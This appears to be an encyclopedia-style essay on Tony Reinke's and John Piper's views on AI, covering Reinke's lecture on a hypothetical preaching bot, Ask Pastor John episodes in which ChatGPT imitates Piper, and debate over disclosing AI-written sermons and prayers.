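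A small test suggests that users should be more careful. The Gospel Coalition reported that seven theologians graded seven AI models on seven of the religious questions people most often type into Google. The Chinese model DeepSeek came first by a wide margin, ahead of ChatGPT, so a user's chance of getting an orthodox answer depends partly on the model. Reinke also told his audience that God governs every chatbot's output. That would include the mistaken outputs, so the doctrine gives no reason to trust a particular answer.

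In the lecture, Reinke asked whether churches still need preachers. He imagined a "Spurgeon AI Preaching Bot 2000", a hologram trained on everything Spurgeon wrote, with elders to prompt it and a school gymnasium to preach in. He said all the technology for it already existed and its sermons could be as good as Spurgeon's. He therefore could not defend human preachers by arguing that machines preach badly.

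Instead he argued from Ezekiel 2 and 3, where God tells the prophet to eat a scroll before he speaks. Reinke takes the eating to mean that a preacher must absorb God's word and be changed by it. When he prepares a sermon, understanding the text takes about 30% of his time. The rest goes into applying it to his own heart, putting it in his own words and finding illustrations. A bot can produce the words, but it has not obeyed them and does not love the congregation. This argument would hold even if AI wrote flawless sermons, because they would still lack a preacher who lives by them.

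Reinke told seminary students that if AI writes their papers or sermons, they bypass the habits that make a preacher. That warning raises a question about his own morning devotional, which does some of the same work for him by drawing four readings together and applying them, though he reads the passages first. He gave no firm rule about how much of the work AI should do. He described one pastor who talks through his text with ChatGPT for an hour every Tuesday and another who has it turn his dictated notes into a first draft, and concluded that AI, used wisely, will make faithful preachers better.

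### The 2022 forecast at the end of 2026

In 2022 Reinke illustrated the singularity with his own job, saying that AI would host the podcast and answer the questions. ChatGPT did not have to be made conscious to write such answers. In February 2025 Piper had it write one in his style, and said that neither Reinke nor the listeners would have known if he had read it aloud.

AI has advanced much further since then. As of the end of 2026, AI agents can complete long software tasks on their own and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. These abilities don't show that AI is conscious, so Reinke may still be right that no computer has awakened. But he was wrong to assume that machines would have to awaken before they could take over human work. AI has not taken every job, and about twenty-five of his imagined thirty years remain, but the scenario now deserves more serious treatment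 than he gave it in the interview.

The same progress weakens one argument in the 2025 lecture. Reinke borrowed from Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, the idea that people learn about themselves by trying to build copies. He added that the shortcomings of a copy show how complex and unique human intelligence is. As AI improves, there are fewer shortcomings to learn from. This problem does not affect his argument from Ezekiel.

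Reinke has said little about the gravest risks. He opened the lecture with a long quotation in which Musk puts the chance of human annihilation at 20%, but he neither accepted nor disputed the figure and moved on to Musk's worry about meaning. He himself listed the dangers of surveillance, lost privacy, the reduction of people to data, bots replacing human relationships, the loss of skills at work, and misinformation. He thought the Vatican had addressed these well in its January 2025 document on AI. He did not discuss regulation or alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Apart from the podcast, no later statement of his on AI has been found, and his views on these subjects cannot be inferred from his silence.

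### Other Christian writers on AI

Christians who write about AI have used Reinke's general theology more than his remarks on AI itself. Gaudet and Ogden, who both work in the public sector, quote him on a generous Creator who filled the universe with uranium, silicon and the other materials of modern technology. They use the passage to argue that people should develop AI humbly, as stewards of something God gave them.

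An essay at Christ Over All cites Reinke's 2022 book three times, for God's oversight of invention, O'Donovan's point about moral questions, and the idea that technology amplifies power. The essay also shows the limits of that last idea. A sling strengthens the arm that swings it, but AI can imitate and even impersonate people, and its makers train it by example. The essay therefore treats AI as a trainee as well as a tool, and warns that people may blame it for wrongs they prompted it to commit.

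## Hosting Ask Pastor John and questioning John Piper about AI

Most of Reinke's audience knows him from *Ask Pastor John*, where he asks the questions and John Piper answers them. Three episodes since 2023 have dealt with AI. Reinke framed the subject in each, but on one practical point his own view is more permissive than Piper's.

In January 2013 Piper was giving up his pulpit and planning a year in Knoxville, Tennessee, and his colleagues wanted to keep him present on the ministry's website. Reinke proposed an audio podcast at a staff lunch on 7 January, as he recalled in Desiring God's *Since You Asked*. He and Piper recorded by telephone three days later and released the first episode on 11 January. Reinke expected the podcast to last about fifteen months, until the Pipers came home, but it kept growing and still had two new episodes a week in November 2026.

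### Choosing the questions

About a year after the podcast launched, Desiring God was receiving more than 400 emails a week for it. Reinke told listeners that the staff read them all but could not reply personally, and that about a third contained questions Piper had already answered. He wanted questions of one or two sentences that would interest many people. He said a question that needed paragraphs of background was probably too detailed and delicate for the podcast. By mid-2018, listeners had sent 60,000 questions, totaling about nine million words.

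Piper spends about an hour and a half studying, thinking and praying over almost every answer. He credits Reinke with evaluating thousands of questions, recording and editing the answers, hosting the programme and scheduling the episodes.

Neither man presents the podcast as a substitute for a local church. At a live recording in Nashville, Piper asked listeners to think of him as a guest preacher. He told them to stop listening if the podcast did not increase their love for the Bible, Jesus, their own church and people outside the faith.

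Desiring God counts nearly 400 million plays of Ask Pastor John, up from 100 million in mid-2018. There are fewer listeners than plays, since one person who has followed the podcast from the start could account for more than 2,000 plays. AI is a small part of the podcast. In 2014 Reinke said that questions about sex, marriage and dating were by far the most popular.

*Ask Pastor John* (Reinke, 2024) condenses 750 episodes into 536 pages. The idea came from donors who emailed Reinke to ask for the one episode that would settle a problem in their family or church. He always found several, so he replied with a digest explaining what each could add. He later spent two years writing a long digest for each of the archive's 28 most popular topics. The selection reflects what listeners wanted to hear, which may not match what Piper considers most important. Reinke described the book as a "podcast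 promo made of paper and ink" that would lead readers to the recordings.

### A tweet in Piper's voice

In "John Piper on ChatGPT", which Desiring God released on 16 October 2023, less than five months before the book came out, Reinke described a machine that might do much of the same job as the book. He told Piper that he had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about artificial intelligence and Christian joy in Piper's voice. The tweet said that AI might bring convenience but should not be mistaken for true joy. Its second sentence began, "Our ultimate satisfaction can only be found in Christ".

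Reinke thought the connections simplistic but admitted that the tweet sounded like Piper. He searched Google for the second sentence and found no earlier use of it by Piper or anyone else, which he called "wild". So ChatGPT had probably not copied the sentence whole, but Piper has taught the idea in it for decades.

Reinke called Piper's life's work "one massive dataset, to put it crudely", and predicted that people would soon be tempted to skip the podcast, the sermons and the books and instead ask an AI model what Piper might say about a moral dilemma or a Bible passage. The model would answer in text, or one day in Piper's voice or in a video that looked like him.

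In January 2023, an essay in Christianity Today had already pointed out that ChatGPT could write a sermon in the style of Spurgeon or Piper. A commercial version of what Reinke described now exists for a very different teacher, the spiritual author Deepak Chopra. According to Northeastern University, Chopra launched an AI companion in November 2025 that draws on ninety-five books and thousands of videos and costs 50 cents per half-hour session.

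Reinke then set the legal issues aside and asked Piper to assume that the generated text was "a reasonably accurate representation" of what he had said. He asked what Piper would want people in the age of "computer-generated John Piper AI" to hear from him about his legacy.

The assumption was useful because it stopped Piper from dismissing AI for making mistakes. But it also removed most of what a listener would need to know before consulting such a chatbot, including who may build one, whether Piper has to consent, how a user would notice an invented quotation, and who would correct it. Piper touched on these questions when he said people were already producing artificial Piper quotations and voices that the average person could not tell from real ones. He was thankful that Reinke had not asked him about the law or detection, since he was no expert.

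### Quadruply cut off

Piper answered from Christian Hedonism. He said God created the universe so that people would both understand him truly and rejoice in him, and that right ideas without joy are barren and even "artificial" in a human mind. He concluded that ChatGPT is "quadruply cut off" from what God intended intelligence for, and gave four reasons:

1. ChatGPT has a kind of intelligence but no affections, Piper's word for the heart's responses to God, such as joy and trust.
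2. Its intelligence comes from a machine and not from a heart.
3. Its causes are all natural, whereas a person can rejoice in God as he really is only after the Holy Spirit has supernaturally given that person a new heart.
4. It can rise no higher than fallen human nature, so it can assemble facts about the world without seeing the glory of God in them.

The first two reasons are nearly the same, since Piper locates the affections in the heart. The third and fourth apply to people as well as machines, as Piper acknowledged when he compared the computer with the "natural man", meaning someone without the new birth. Both apply to an unconverted doctor, for example, who can still diagnose an illness correctly. Common grace gives a Christian reason to be glad of that doctor and of a useful chatbot.

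Piper said he would like people to see his works as the fruit of a fallible mind and heart that God had touched and enabled to see his glory. He did not say whether people should use a Piper chatbot, and Reinke's question, with legal and accuracy concerns set aside, did not require him to. His answer gives listeners a reason to value the man behind the words, but lacking a heart does not distinguish a chatbot from a printed book. Piper said at the launch of Reinke's book that the living voice carries affections better than writing, yet he still writes books. He could reply that an author felt what a book expresses, while a chatbot only rearranges the words of someone who did.

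### The 857-word test

Reinke returned to the subject on 24 February 2025 in "Should I Use AI to Help Me Write Sermons?", where he read out two emails. In Desiring God's transcript, an anonymous pastor asks whether AI may help draft a sermon if he reviews and adjusts the result. A college-ministry leader who finds writing frustrating asks about giving AI true facts and using it for a newsletter to supporters, but worries that this might mislead them.

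Piper had prepared by asking ChatGPT for an 800-word answer, in his own theology and style, about the dangers of a pastor using AI. ChatGPT produced 857 words in five seconds, with an introduction, five points, several Bible quotations and a conclusion. Piper called it "excellent, unbelievable" and thought it would have passed for his own.

This is better evidence for Reinke's prediction than the tweet was, because Piper himself judged the imitation. But the essay seems to have differed from Piper's real answer. The five headings he read out were disconnection from the divine, impersonal ministry, theological integrity, ethical compromise and the idolatry of efficiency. None of them mentions a pastor's gift of teaching, which was the basis of Piper's case against AI sermon drafts. Someone who asked the chatbot for Piper's view would have received a convincing essay in his style but might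 have missed one of his main reasons.

Piper distinguished between using ChatGPT for information and using it for composition. Asking it for the symptoms of Parkinson's disease is "relatively old school", he said, because people have always learned from reference books and one another. He also said pastors could use it for inspiration, as they use commentaries and songs, but told them not to use it for composition unless they give it credit.

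He objected first that uncredited AI writing deceives people. If he had read the 857 words as his own, he said, "it would have been wicked", because Christians must not plant false beliefs about themselves in other people's minds. He told the ministry leader to put a clear notice at the top of any newsletter ChatGPT had written, and predicted that the supporters wouldn't like it.

Piper's second objection was to sermons drafted by ChatGPT. He was "appalled" at the thought of a pastor checking and customising one, and said that older websites offering ready-made outlines had always appalled him too. The New Testament requires a pastor to be able to teach, which for Piper includes understanding a passage, feeling what it should make people feel and explaining it clearly. He thinks a man without that gift should not be a pastor.

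A pastor who discloses that ChatGPT wrote his draft has deceived nobody, but he may still lack the gift of teaching, so disclosure answers only the first objection. It would solve the ministry leader's problem, which is only one of honesty. Piper's distinction between information and composition is also less clear than it sounds, since his own example of information was a hundred-word paragraph that ChatGPT composed. His real objection is to presenting the machine's words as one's own.

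### Christians who accept more help

Piper did not discuss writers who give AI a finished draft to improve. In SharperIron's *Should I Use AI to Help Me Write Sermons?*, a forum thread about the episode, one commenter described having ChatGPT rewrite original emails and announcements and being "constantly amazed at the results". Piper's charge of deceit is weak here, because the facts and purpose are the sender's own and few readers of a church announcement care who arranged its sentences. The charge is stronger for a personal letter or a sermon, where people take the words as evidence of the writer's heart.

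Point of View, a Christian radio programme, cites a 2025 survey in which nearly two thirds of the church leaders questioned used AI tools to prepare sermons. Those tools included Grammarly, which edits prose, so the share who had AI write a first draft may be smaller.

Reinke seems to accept more AI help with sermons than Piper does. Within weeks of this episode, in the Phoenix lecture, he raised no objection to the pastor who has AI write a draft from dictated notes. That pastor supplies the thoughts himself, so his practice is easier to defend than asking AI for a sermon from nothing, but it still conflicts with Piper's recent advice to pastors not to let ChatGPT write the first draft.

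The theologian Alastair Roberts questioned Piper's reasoning on other grounds. In April 2025 Piper read a conference audience a prayer that ChatGPT had written, and people responded with "amens," according to AM 1380 The Answer's *John Piper Reads Prayer Written by AI, Then Asks*. Piper then told them that it came from a machine and was not praise. Roberts agreed that no AI can worship, but he replied in Christianity Today's *The Real Problem with AI Prayers* (2025) that much human prayer is mechanical too, and that Christians make the Lord's Prayer their own by taking it to heart, though they did not compose it. If authorship does not decide whether words are prayer, the people who said "amen" and meant it may have been praying.

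### "Where AI Fails"

In the third episode, released on 16 April 2026, a listener named Daniel asked how to answer a friend who thought emotions were unimportant in the Christian life. The question was not about AI, but Reinke began his introduction with the subject. He said computers were improving at a rate people would never match, asked whether AI would replace everyone "by making our lives pointless", and answered no. This question was similar to the one about human value in his Phoenix lecture.

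Piper gave Daniel two reasons why emotions matter. The first was that Christians cannot suffer as they should without joy in God. The second was AI, a reason he said was too recent to appear in any of his books. He said that people who think reason or language is the essence of being human are in trouble, because "Suddenly a machine can think and speak better than you can", and better than he can. Piper places that essence in the soul's capacity to see and enjoy the glory of Jesus.

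The episode adds a claim about human identity to the earlier claims about God's purpose and honest ministry. Piper also grants that AI can do more than he did in 2023, when he supposed that a ChatGPT essay on Augustine would earn a passing grade in a typical university class. This doesn't weaken his argument, which never depended on AI being bad at anything. But the argument persuades only people who share his account of the soul. He asserts that no machine will ever enjoy God, and he offers little to settle whether machines might come to have feelings.

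Even if Piper is right that machines cannot worship, that does not show whether they are useful or safe. A medical program can read a scan correctly without loving God, or miss a tumour because of a fault unrelated to its lack of a soul. Piper accepts that AI can be useful without worshipping when he lets pastors consult ChatGPT for information. He is less careful about safety. In 2025 he said that the difference between intelligence and emotion "frees us from an overly fearful reaction" to AI. That difference may free a Christian from the fear that machines will take humanity's place in worship, but it does not protect anyone from false medical advice, fraud or a system that its makers cannot control.

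The headline of Ross's (2026) interview with a ministry technologist, *Is AI going to kill us?*, pairs the question of whether AI will kill people with the question of whether it has a soul. Reinke did not ask Piper the first question in any of the three episodes. Victory Radio's *Ask Pastor John with John Piper* lists the programmes up to 5 November 2026, and no title or description after "Where AI Fails" mentions AI.
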